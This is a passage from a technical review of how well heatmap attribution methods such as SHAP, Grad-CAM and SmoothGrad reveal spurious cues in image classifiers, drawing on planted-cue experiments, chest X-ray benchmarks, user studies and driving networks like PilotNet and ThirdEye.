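The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. LIME and SHAP hide parts of the picture in many combinations and estimate from the outputs how much each part contributed. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture, where randomly placed scores would have given 40%. It still put nearly a third of its score on pixels that had nothing to do with the label.

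Success also depended on the cue. SHAP found watermarks more easily when the lettering was larger, but people most need help with faint cues, and no method found those reliably. During training, a network's accuracy could rise only if it relied more on the cue, but the share rose consistently only in SHAP's maps of watermarks.

The maps were also better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing. This matters for a classifier that outputs "no pedestrian" because some feature is absent, since the picture may contain nothing for the map to highlight. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured the share over every region where a cue could have appeared. A model may rely on the absence of a watermark at the top of a picture, in which case a map that highlights the empty strip would be correct.

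Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights in small recurrent networks that classified beer reviews. They changed all the articles in each review to "the" or "a", depending on a randomly assigned label, so that only the articles predicted the label. The networks sorted over 97% of the reviews correctly. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of only 10.3% of the attention weight, close to their 7.9% share of the words. The networks weren't transformers, so these numbers don't carry over to a vision-language model. But they are a good reason to test such a model's attention maps with a planted cue before using the maps as evidence.

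### When the tester does not know the cue

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether heatmaps would help an engineer who receives a finished model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one class of each dataset, they planted a known cue: a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background.

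They confirmed reliance by adding the cue to pictures that did not have it:

spurious score = share of these pictures that the model moves into the cue's class, counting only pictures it had put in another class

Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and models that scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class counted as sound.

When the picture contained the cue, the result depended heavily on what the cue looked like. Over the three datasets and four methods, the SSIM between the maps and an ideal map that highlighted only the cue was 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag, but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The exact numbers for the blur are uncertain, because an appendix table gives much higher values for it in the hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper does not explain the difference. Even a perfect map would be hard to interpret, because a brightly coloured background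 shows where the model found its evidence but not that the evidence was the blur.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. The researchers simulated this by comparing the maps of faulty and sound models on ordinary pictures. For the tag, the SSIM was between 0.64 and 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.32 and 0.42 with gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert the engineer. By their own rule of thumb, however, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. The difference is hard to interpret, since two sound models trained separately might also produce different maps, and a map of a picture without a tag can't highlight the tag. The researchers sensibly advise testers who want to confirm a suspected cue to use pictures that contain it and to compute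 the map for the class that the cue predicts.

In a second user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated models on the same five-point scale. Only some of the 200 were told that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings for a model that did rely on such a cue.

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told |
|---|---|---|
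| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Heatmaps made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the faulty model, even when they knew what kind of fault to look for. Only those who used concept activation and had been told about possible cues rejected it. In concept activation, the user names a concept such as "hospital tag" and supplies example pictures, and software measures how strongly the concept affects the model's prediction of a class. The method therefore only tests cues the user already suspects.

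### Maps that accuse a sound model

The most damaging result of the 2022 study comes from models that did not use the tag. Adebayo and colleagues gave these models pictures with the tag and measured how closely their heatmaps matched the ideal heatmap for a model that relies on it.

| Pictures and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
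| Hands, model uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, model uses the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, model ignores the tag | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, model uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

For the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it than when the model used it. With SmoothGrad on the knee X-rays, the two cases barely differed. Part of the similarity may come from areas that are blank in both the map and the ideal, so readers can learn little from a single number. The gap between each pair of rows is more informative, and it is often small.

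Guided backpropagation scored highest of the four methods at highlighting the tag, both when the model used the tag and when it ignored it. This would be expected, because the method partly reproduces the edges in an image, and printed letters have sharp edges. A test that included only the faulty models, which used the tag, would have ranked guided backpropagation as the best method.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) compared maps between pairs of models and pairs of pictures to check whether a feature scored higher where the model relied on it more. They reported that some methods are more likely than others to give a high score to features that matter little to the model.

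If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag that the model ignores, a developer may wrongly suspect the model of relying on the tag, which does little harm. But if the map highlights the tag because it is conspicuous, it may also highlight a conspicuous pedestrian that the model ignores. An assessor is unlikely to question that map and may be falsely reassured that the model responds to the pedestrian.

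### What software can find in the same maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information about unknown cues than people can see, and criticised the 2022 study's measures. In their test with simple shapes, pure noise used in place of the heatmaps still scored 0.965 for finding a known cue, compared with 1.000 for perfect maps. Noise had scored almost zero in the birds and dogs experiment, so what an SSIM value means depends heavily on the pictures and on how the maps are scaled.

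Their alternative replaces the human reader with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart on integrated gradients maps from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60. If the maps contain no information about the cue, the classifier should be right about half the time.

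The tests used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole picture. The table gives the classifier's accuracy overall and on the hardest pictures, which had no cue and belonged to a class that the cue did not predict.

| Cue | dSprites, all | dSprites, hardest | 3dshapes, all | 3dshapes, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
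| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The hardest 3dshapes maps contained nothing a person could recognise as a sign of the fault, yet the classifier was almost always right. For these data, heatmaps therefore do contain information about an unseen cue.

But this does not solve the engineer's problem. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each cue, using models they knew relied on it, whereas the engineer has one model and doesn't know which cue to train for. The two groups of models were also trained on different pictures, so the classifier may have detected traces of that difference rather than reliance on the cue. A developer who already suspects a cue can paste it into some pictures and see whether the output changes, which takes much less work than training 200 models.

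### Rules that involve several regions

In these experiments, a tag or background alone could determine the answer. In traffic, the right response often depends on a combination of cues, and Kim and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example of a task that may require combining them. To test such cases, they made small black pictures containing up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. By choosing the labels, they taught convolutional networks seven rules, two of which depended on one object and five on several. They confirmed that the networks had learned each rule by testing them on new pictures that differed in only one object.

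Under one rule, the small box determined the answer if the large box was present, and the letter determined it otherwise. A comparable driving rule would be to decide based on the lamp if there is a traffic light, and otherwise based on whether somebody is in the road.

For each map, Kim and colleagues calculated what share of the total score fell on the objects that determined the answer, and counted a method as successful if the share was more than half. With one-object rules, most methods succeeded on average, but gradients, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation did not. All methods got worse when the picture contained additional objects that the network ignored.

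For rules involving several objects, the average share was mostly below half. Only one version of LRP succeeded on every arrangement of objects, and only for the rule that required both boxes. For the rule that resembles the traffic light example, every method failed on pictures with the large box. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a reader could not have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

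The black backgrounds probably made some methods look better than they are. Methods that multiply by the pixel values give black pixels a score of zero, so all their nonzero scores fall on the objects. When Kim and colleagues put photographs of baseball stadiums behind the objects, the results got worse. In the worst cases, every method was far below the threshold even for one-object rules. A street scene contains many more objects than these pictures, so results there are unlikely to be better.

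### Which driving cues a heatmap could reveal

Whether a heatmap exposes a wrong cue depends mainly on whether the cue is visible, confined to one place and separate from the object, and whether the tester knows to look for it. The horse tag met the first three conditions, and a viewer could recognise it as wrong without suspecting it beforehand. The table applies these conditions to cues that a pedestrian classifier might learn. Its entries are inferences from experiments on animal images, X-rays and simple shapes, not results from street scenes.

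| Cue | Visible | In one place | Separate from the person | Likely to make a tester suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp or dirt on the lens | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Zebra crossing or parked bicycle | Yes | Yes | Often not | Not always |
| Texture of the road surface | Faintly | No | No | Rarely |
| Lighting or time of day | As a general impression | No | No | Rarely |
| Blur or sensor noise | Barely | No | No | Rarely |

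In driving data, a timestamp printed on the image is the cue most like the tag in the horse photos. If one camera recorded most of the pedestrians and printed the time in the corner, a heatmap could well reveal that the classifier uses the timestamp. But it might also highlight the timestamp when the classifier doesn't use it, so the developer still has to cover the timestamp and rerun the model to check.

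Objects that often appear with pedestrians, such as crossings, are harder to judge. A crossing is easy to see, but its stripes run under the person's feet, where a coarse heatmap can't separate the two. A tester may also consider the crossing a sensible cue. And a heatmap that highlights both the person and the stripes may not show whether the classifier needs both.

Road texture differs from the bamboo forest because the road is relevant to driving. Bamboo is clearly a bad reason to answer "dog", but when a heatmap highlights asphalt, the model could be using the texture, the lane markings or the free space around the person. The heatmap doesn't show which, because it only marks a location.

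A heatmap cannot show whether a model relies on the time of day, because a change in lighting affects every pixel. The region that contains the cue is the whole image, so every heatmap, even a random one, puts 100% of its score inside that region. The same is true of sensor noise and of blur across the whole frame.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before anyone explains the real model. The developer trains models that are certain to use a known cue and checks whether the planned attribution method highlights it. For a driving model, the dry run should use the same type of network, because results from small convolutional classifiers may not hold for a large transformer. It should also include models without a planted cue, and the assessors shouldn't know which models have one or what it is. The developer can then count how often the assessors find the cue and how often they report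 one that the model doesn't use.

An alarm is weaker evidence of a fault when false alarms are common. Suppose that one classifier in ten relies on a wrong cue, and that assessors raise an alarm for 80% of the faulty classifiers and 40% of the sound ones. An alarm then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to only about 18% (0.08 divided by 0.44). Rates measured in a dry run apply only to cues like those the developer planted. For example, a developer who measured the rates with timestamps would still not know how often assessors miss a classifier that relies on lighting.

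## Comparing heatmaps with what people expect to see

Without a planted cue, nobody knows what a heatmap should highlight, so the most common check is to have a person mark the object the model should be using and measure how well the heatmap overlaps with it. The score depends on both the model and the heatmap, so a good or bad result can have several causes. Most of the careful measurements come from chest X-rays, where radiologists have marked large collections of images and a wrong output can harm a patient.

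### The pointing game and intersection over union

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel in the heatmap. It counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the marked region and a miss if it doesn't. Over a set of images,

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Intersection over union, or IoU, uses the whole highlighted region. The tester picks a threshold, keeps the pixels that score above it, and calculates

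IoU = area inside both regions / area inside at least one of them

Suppose a crop from a street scene is divided into a ten-by-ten grid of equal squares. An assessor draws a box around a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, 2 squares wide and 6 high, for a total of 12 squares. The heatmap highlights a 4-by-4 block around the pedestrian's feet, and 6 of its 16 squares lie inside the box. Together the two regions cover 12 + 16 − 6 = 22 squares, so the IoU is 6/22, or about 0.27. If the brightest square is one of those 6, the heatmap also counts as a hit in the pointing game.

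The size of the marked region affects both scores. A random dot would hit this box 12% of the time, but it would hit a pedestrian 40% of the time if they filled 40% of the crop. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) uses IoU alongside the pointing game because large boxes can make a method look better than it is.

IoU also depends on the threshold. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew boxes around the parts of X-ray heatmaps above 50% of each map's range. With class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, the typical box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's. A box that size can't have an IoU above 1/5.92, or 0.17, even if it is perfectly centred. For the same heatmaps, raising the threshold to 70% increased the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 from 52.7% to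 58.8%, but cut the share that reached 0.5 from 14.1% to 7.1%.

### What a high or low score can mean

The table shows the overlap a tester would expect for two of the zebra-crossing classifiers, assuming for now that the stripes are well away from the person.

| Classifier | Heatmap | Overlap with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the person | Faithful | High |
| Uses the person | Highlights the wrong place | Low |
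| Uses the stripes | Faithful | Low |
| Uses the stripes | Traces whatever objects are in the picture | High |

A faithful map of the stripes classifier gets a low score even though it exposes the fault that a developer needs to find. A developer who blames the attribution method for the low score might replace it with one that traces objects, which would raise the score but hide the fault.

In a real street scene, the stripes are close to the person. The 6 shared squares in the worked example contain the pedestrian's legs and the paint behind them. A classifier that uses the legs and one that uses the paint could both produce this block of 16 squares, and both maps would get an IoU of 0.27 and a hit.

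A finer heatmap would not necessarily help, because the assessor's box also contains the road between the person's legs. If the brightest pixel lies on a white stripe between the ankles, it still counts as a hit in the pointing game. Tracing the person's outline instead would help only if the map could distinguish a shin from the paint beside it, which a Grad-CAM map usually can't.

### How well heatmaps match radiologists

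CheXlocalize, a benchmark of X-rays from Stanford Hospital, lets researchers compare heatmaps directly with experts' judgments. Two radiologists outlined each finding, such as an enlarged heart or a lesion in the lung. Three others separately outlined the findings and marked the most representative point of each. How closely they agreed with the first two gives a human score to compare with the heatmaps' scores.

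The original comparison on these X-rays tested seven attribution methods on ten findings, and all seven did worse overall than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its hit rate averaged 29.4% below the radiologists'. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. On two findings, however, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did.

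One result shows how hard it is to tell from a low overlap score whether the map or the model is at fault. When detecting pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the classifier ranked an X-ray with a device above one without 96.9% of the time, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. The classifier may have recognised the devices while the coarse map missed these thin objects. Or it may have relied on something else that tends to appear in X-rays of very ill patients, in which case the map was right.

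*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) repeats the comparison with newly trained networks. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the radiologists' points were hits 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer. The convolutional network's rate ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts at one hospital to 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at another.

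The transformer's low score is probably due more to Grad-CAM than to the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues also computed maps with LIME and SHAP. For the transformer, these two methods agreed moderately on how concentrated the scores were in the chest (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM agreed little with either (0.08 to 0.22). An assessor who had only the Grad-CAM hit rate might have concluded that the transformer relied on the wrong parts of the image.

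### Overlap scores for maps that ignore the model

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on two X-ray collections, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. They treated each pixel's score as a guess about whether the pixel lay inside the marked region. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked region, and recall is the share of that region that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises both over all thresholds, and a perfect map scores 1.

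They also scored a map that used no classifier. It was the average of all regions marked in the training and validation images, so it was the same for every patient.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attribution method (integrated gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked regions | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
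| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map shows where the disease usually appears, regardless of the X-ray being examined. Only XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients scores over segments of the picture, overlapped with the disease significantly better than this map did.

Networks with random weights also did surprisingly well. On the pneumonia images, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients located the disease about as well with a random network as with the trained one, and the two SmoothGrad variants did better with the random network. The random network had learned nothing, so its overlap scores reflect the attribution methods and the images.

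XRAI localised best, but it failed the weight randomisation test on both collections. Guided backpropagation passed. This is consistent with its earlier failures, because Arun and colleagues judged the maps after randomising every layer, whereas the earlier failures mainly concerned the top layers.

Their repeatability test compared the maps of two networks with the same design, trained separately. On the pneumothorax images, the SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.643 for XRAI and 0.176 for SmoothGrad. Low similarity doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different details. XRAI's failure on the randomisation test suggests that its maps may depend mostly on the input image, which could explain its higher score.

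Qiu used a control that keeps more of the heatmap, preserving the size of each box drawn from it but changing the position, by shifting the box, placing it at random or centring it in the image. He compared the original boxes with whichever control did best for each finding. On 984 marked boxes, averaged over eight findings, 53.3% of the Grad-CAM boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, against 36.3% for the controls. A method could therefore get much of the score without locating the disease. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position met a similar criterion on every X-ray.

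After he set aside enlarged hearts, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping clearly beat their controls on only two to four of the seven remaining findings. Radiologists beat theirs on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested in CheXlocalize, depending on how he drew the boxes and which group he used as the reference. The radiologists' test was slightly easier because it included only findings that both groups had marked, but it shows that the controls can be beaten.

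Two other maps in the same study give the clearest evidence that overlap can rise without faithfulness. Qiu made one without using the classifier. A separate network, trained without disease labels, measured how unusual each patch of an X-ray was compared with the same patch in 1,000 others. Even so, 50.4% of this map's boxes reached an IoU of 0.1, compared with 48.4% for class activation mapping and 53.3% for Grad-CAM. When he multiplied this map by the classifier's own map, the share rose to 59.8%. He also covered patches of the X-rays and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The combined map had the best overlap but was the least faithful of the three he compared, because it matched these changes worst. He developed the combination on the same boxes he used to score it, so its lead in overlap may be overstated, but that wouldn't explain its poor match with the classifier.

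The same problem could arise with pedestrians. A pedestrian crop usually has the person in the middle, so a fixed blob in the centre would score well in the pointing game. A developer who reports an overlap score should also report the scores for a fixed map, a moved box and a randomised network on the same pictures.

### Plausible maps for wrong outputs

Overlap scores normally cover only images that contain the object. An operator, however, needs to know whether a particular output is wrong and has no marked region to consult. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help with this. They trained both networks on X-rays from a hospital in the United States and tested them on new X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms.

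They measured a map's plausibility by how far its scores concentrated in the chest:

enrichment = share of the score inside the chest / share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest takes up 60% of the picture and receives 90% of the score, the enrichment is 1.5. A score spread evenly over the picture gives 1. The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen correct report had higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one. An uninformative measure would give 50%. The table shows the convolutional network's results for enrichment and for its confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the decision threshold.

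| X-rays | Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

For the transformer, enrichment stayed between 52% and 54% everywhere. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed a weight randomisation test, so the maps depended on the models, but they didn't show which outputs were wrong.

In Hanoi, the convolutional network's heatmaps gave some information about which of its findings were wrong. About 57 of every 100 findings it reported there were wrong. Keeping the 50 with the most chest-centred heatmaps would leave about 25 wrong findings, while keeping the 50 most confident would leave about 21. But nobody could have relied on the heatmaps in advance, because at the training hospital more concentrated maps had gone with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence. A detector that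 Chapagai and colleagues calibrated there therefore gave enrichment a negative weight. The relationship was reversed in Hanoi, so that weight made the detector worse. Much of the reversal probably came from a different mix of diseases.

A false alarm often has a plausible heatmap because the network reports a disease when something in the chest resembles it, and a faithful map highlights that place. Similarly, if a detector mistakes a person on a poster for a pedestrian, a faithful map will cover the figure on the poster, and its position won't alert an assessor to the mistake. For a missed pedestrian, there may be no map to inspect, because if the detector draws no box, the software has no detection to explain.

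Enrichment is a coarse measure, because a heatmap can lie inside the chest and still miss the disease. Also, the training hospital's labels came from written reports, so some of the "false alarms" there were probably correct. But the Stanford and Hanoi labels came from panels of radiologists, and the heatmaps added nothing useful to confidence there either.

### What people do with heatmaps

People might notice things in a heatmap that these measures miss, so several groups have studied how people use the maps. In an online study, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) compared groups of participants who tried to understand an image classifier (*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*). LRP maps helped participants learn about some specific image features the classifier was sensitive to. This agrees with the husky experiment, in which many more students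 mentioned the snow after seeing explanations. But the maps gave participants very limited help in predicting the classifier's output for new images.

These two results are consistent. A person can notice that a classifier responds to snow just by seeing which areas are coloured. To predict its output for a new picture, they also need to know whether the snow counts for or against "wolf", how strongly, and what happens when other features are present, none of which a one-colour heatmap shows.

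Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured whether heatmaps help people and software classify pictures together. On everyday ImageNet photos, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, teams using heatmaps were less accurate than the software alone. This can happen if people overturn more correct answers than they fix mistakes. For example, if a classifier gets 85 of 100 pictures right, and a person corrects 5 of its mistakes but overturns 10 of its correct answers, the team gets only 80 right. Nguyen and colleagues also found that automatic scores of heatmap quality correlated poorly with how well the teams did, so developers can't rely on these scores instead of testing heatmaps on people.

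Heatmaps may also make wrong outputs more convincing. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, evaluated four methods with participants recruited online. The methods included Grad-CAM and two networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Participants who saw an explanation generally believed that the prediction was correct, a result that covers more than heatmaps. This doesn't prove that the explanations caused the belief, since people may trust software anyway. But an assessor who tends to believe explained predictions is a poor safeguard against wrong ones. The paper acknowledges that its set-up is still far from real-world use.

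Professionals may also misjudge heatmaps. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians with heatmaps interpreted images no better than clinicians who saw only the model's prediction. They cite another in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly, although its maps partly reproduce the photograph. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which a systematically biased model harmed clinicians' decisions, and showing them explanations did not offset the harm.

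In the largest of these experiments, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods on 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the system varied widely from one scenario to another. Heatmaps also had mixed results for the quality testers in the planted-cue experiments. A company that wants its assessors to catch pedestrian classifiers that rely on crossings would therefore have to test the assessors on that task with heatmaps and compare them with a group that sees none.

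## Heatmap studies on driving models

Most of the evidence so far comes from animal photographs, simple shapes and X-rays. Researchers have tested heatmaps on driving networks since 2017, but each study covers only some of the four steps from a highlighted region to a conclusion about the model.

### Shifting what PilotNet's map highlights

PilotNet, a steering network from the chip maker NVIDIA, takes a single image from a front camera and outputs the inverse of the turning radius, so zero means straight ahead. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) wanted a heatmap that would help people trust the network and that the test car's own computer could produce while driving.

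Their method averages all the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one grid of activity. It enlarges the grid from the top layer, multiplies it by the grid from the layer below, and repeats this down to the image. It doesn't use gradients or the steering output. Multiplying the grids means a region has to be active in every layer to stand out. For example, if a lane line, a parked car and a patch of sky have average activities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in one layer and 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in the next, their scores are 0.72, 0.10 and 0.01.

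This calculation stops at the last convolutional layer, so the three fully connected layers can't affect the map. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would get identical maps even if one steered by the lane line and the other by the parked car. The map also can't show whether the lane line turns the car left or right. The method therefore depends on only part of the trained model (step 1) and fails the steering equivalent of the class comparison (step 2) by design.

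The maps still looked sensible. They highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, where a road had no markings, the cars parked beside it. They did not highlight a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far as the researchers knew, the training data contained no vehicles of that kind.

Bojarski and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering (step 3). They selected every pixel above a threshold, widened the selection by 30 pixels in all directions, and shifted it sideways while keeping the rest of the picture in place. The median change in steering over 200 images was nearly as large as when they shifted the whole picture. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

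This is evidence of reliance because it measures the output after an intervention. But the widening makes the test easier to pass. A lane line one pixel wide becomes a strip 61 pixels wide, and Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much of the picture the widened regions covered. They also didn't compare the result with shifting same-sized regions chosen by an edge detector, which would probably have included the lane markings too. Because they moved all the highlighted objects together, the result doesn't show which ones mattered. The lane markings could have produced the whole effect without the highlighted cars.

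### Masking the regions that attention selects

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested highlighted regions one at a time. They built attention into a steering network. The network divides the image into 200 positions, gives each a weight, and multiplies its features by that weight before computing the steering command. The weights add up to 1, and software enlarges them into a heatmap.

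They then checked which bright areas of the heatmap affected the steering. They sampled 500 points from the heatmap, with more points where the attention was stronger, and grouped nearby points into blobs. They blacked out the blobs in the image one at a time and measured how much worse the steering prediction became. On one dataset 62% of the blobs made no real difference, and on another 58%. The final display showed only the blobs that affected the prediction.

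More than half of the highlighted regions therefore failed step 3, even though the attention weights were part of the network's own calculation. Kim and Canny don't regard this as a malfunction. They argue that attention has to pick out every place that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, and that later layers identify what is there. On this account, an attention map shows which regions the network examined, including those that contained no useful evidence.

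The filter can also remove regions that the network uses. If either of two lane lines is enough to keep the car in its lane, blacking out one at a time changes little, so the filter removes both from the display. The procedure also measures loss of accuracy instead of change in output. Suppose the human driver steered at 2 degrees and the network outputs 5 degrees because of a shadow. If blacking out the shadow brings the output to 3 degrees, the error falls from 3 degrees to 1, so the filter discards the shadow, which is the region a developer looking for faults would most want to see.

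The maps also depended on a training penalty that Kim and Canny used to encourage the network to spread its attention more widely. As they raised the penalty from 0 to 10 to 20, the attention maps became visibly wider, but the average steering error on one dataset stayed between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees. The same network without attention had an error of 2.58 degrees. The three networks were trained separately and may have relied on different features, but a developer could not infer from a wide map that good steering required all the highlighted areas.

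Their 16 hours of video came mostly from daytime motorway driving in clear weather, so the results provide little evidence about step 4 for city streets. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reported less success with this kind of attention map. Adding ordinary attention to the driving network ChauffeurNet produced "vague and verbose" maps that did not make the network easier to interpret.

### Grad-CAM as an automated test

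*Test Automation with Grad-CAM Heatmaps* (Borg, Jabangwe et al., 2021) proposes adding heatmaps to the software that automatically trains, tests and releases models, because a person can't inspect a heatmap for every image each time a model is retrained. For each test image, a program would compare the Grad-CAM map with a box around the object and raise an alarm if the highlighted pixels were in the wrong place.

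They planned this check but didn't test it. Instead, they inspected heatmaps from a small classifier by eye. The classifier's camera hung in a pedestrian underpass in Helsingborg, Sweden, not in a car. It sorted images into pedestrian, dog walker, cyclist and empty, and the classifier was right on 80% of 110 daytime test images.

One map led to a plausible explanation of an error. At night, the classifier labelled a pedestrian "cyclist" with 93% confidence, and the map highlighted the whole length of the kerb. The researchers checked the training pictures and found that several cyclists appeared beside a dark puddle along the kerb. They suggest that the classifier mistook night-time shadows for the puddle. But they didn't paint a puddle into other pictures, or remove the shadow from this one, to see whether the label changed, so their account of what the classifier relied on remained an untested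 hypothesis.

Two other examples from Borg and colleagues show how the automated check could go wrong. In one, the classifier labelled a dog walker "cyclist" with 99.6% confidence, and the map highlighted the area around the dog. The picture would have passed a check against the box because the highlighted pixels were in the right place. In the other, they averaged the maps of the whole test set. The average showed strong activity in the top right corner, but they found nothing in that part of the training pictures that could have affected the labels. An automated check might have raised an alarm that nobody could resolve.

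### Predicting failures from heatmaps

Some researchers use heatmaps without asking anyone to look at them. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, turned them into a warning system that runs while the car drives. They used DAVE-2, the network design that NVIDIA later renamed PilotNet, and let it steer around a track in a simulator. The program, called ThirdEye, computes a SmoothGrad map for each camera frame and reduces it to a single number, in one of three ways:

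- the average score over the whole map
- the average change from the previous frame's map
- the error of a second network that tries to reconstruct the map after learning from maps of normal driving

ThirdEye records these numbers during normal driving in sunshine and sets a threshold for raising an alarm, which normal driving should exceed only 5% of the time. The researchers tested it on 349 occasions when the car left the track. Some happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, conditions absent from the network's training data. About two thirds happened in sunshine with faulty versions of the network, which other researchers had made by, for example, training on wrong labels.

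The ThirdEye paper compares its program with SelfOracle, an earlier program that applies the reconstruction method to the camera image without examining the steering network. In the table, the first number is the percentage of failures that the program predicted one to three seconds ahead, and the second is the percentage of its alarms that were correct.

| Cause of failure | ThirdEye, average score | ThirdEye, change between frames | SelfOracle |
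|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 90, 39 | 100, 30 | 87, 23 |
| Milder weather | 78, 44 | 96, 34 | 98, 23 |
| Faulty network | 100, 82 | 100, 69 | 74, 48 |

ThirdEye had its clearest advantage on the faulty networks. These networks drove on an ordinary sunny road, so the camera images gave little warning until the car was leaving it. The heatmaps must therefore have contained some information about the networks as well as the pictures, which is evidence for step 1. In milder weather, SelfOracle predicted as many failures as ThirdEye but raised more false alarms. Stocco and colleagues report a combined score of 33% for SelfOracle in severe conditions, but the averages in the table would give about 68%. Averaging over different weather conditions may explain part of the gap, so the separate percentages are a safer comparison.

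Heatmaps can predict failures without being faithful. The first score averages the whole map, so scrambling the positions of its pixels would leave every alarm unchanged. Yet this score predicted all the failures of the faulty networks and had the fewest false alarms. The second score would also stay the same if every frame's map were scrambled in the same way. A method whose maps always highlight the sky but become brighter in fog could predict failures well and still be completely wrong about what the driving model relies on.

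It is also unclear why ThirdEye works. The researchers expected maps to become fainter and more scattered before a failure, which should lower the average score. But the alarm sounds when the score rises above the threshold.

A developer could still use such a monitor, but its success would not be evidence for step 3. The monitor would need separate tests for each use, because the study covers one lane-keeping network on one simulator, with no pedestrians, and counts only failures in which the car left the road.

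### A map for comparing real and simulated scenes

Developers test driving systems in simulators because they can't stage every dangerous situation on a road. A network could give the same output for a real scene and its simulated copy while using different features of each, such as the lane markings in the real image and an artefact in the sky of the simulated one. A tester who compares only the outputs may conclude that the simulation is a good substitute, but the network might behave differently on the road in the next scene.

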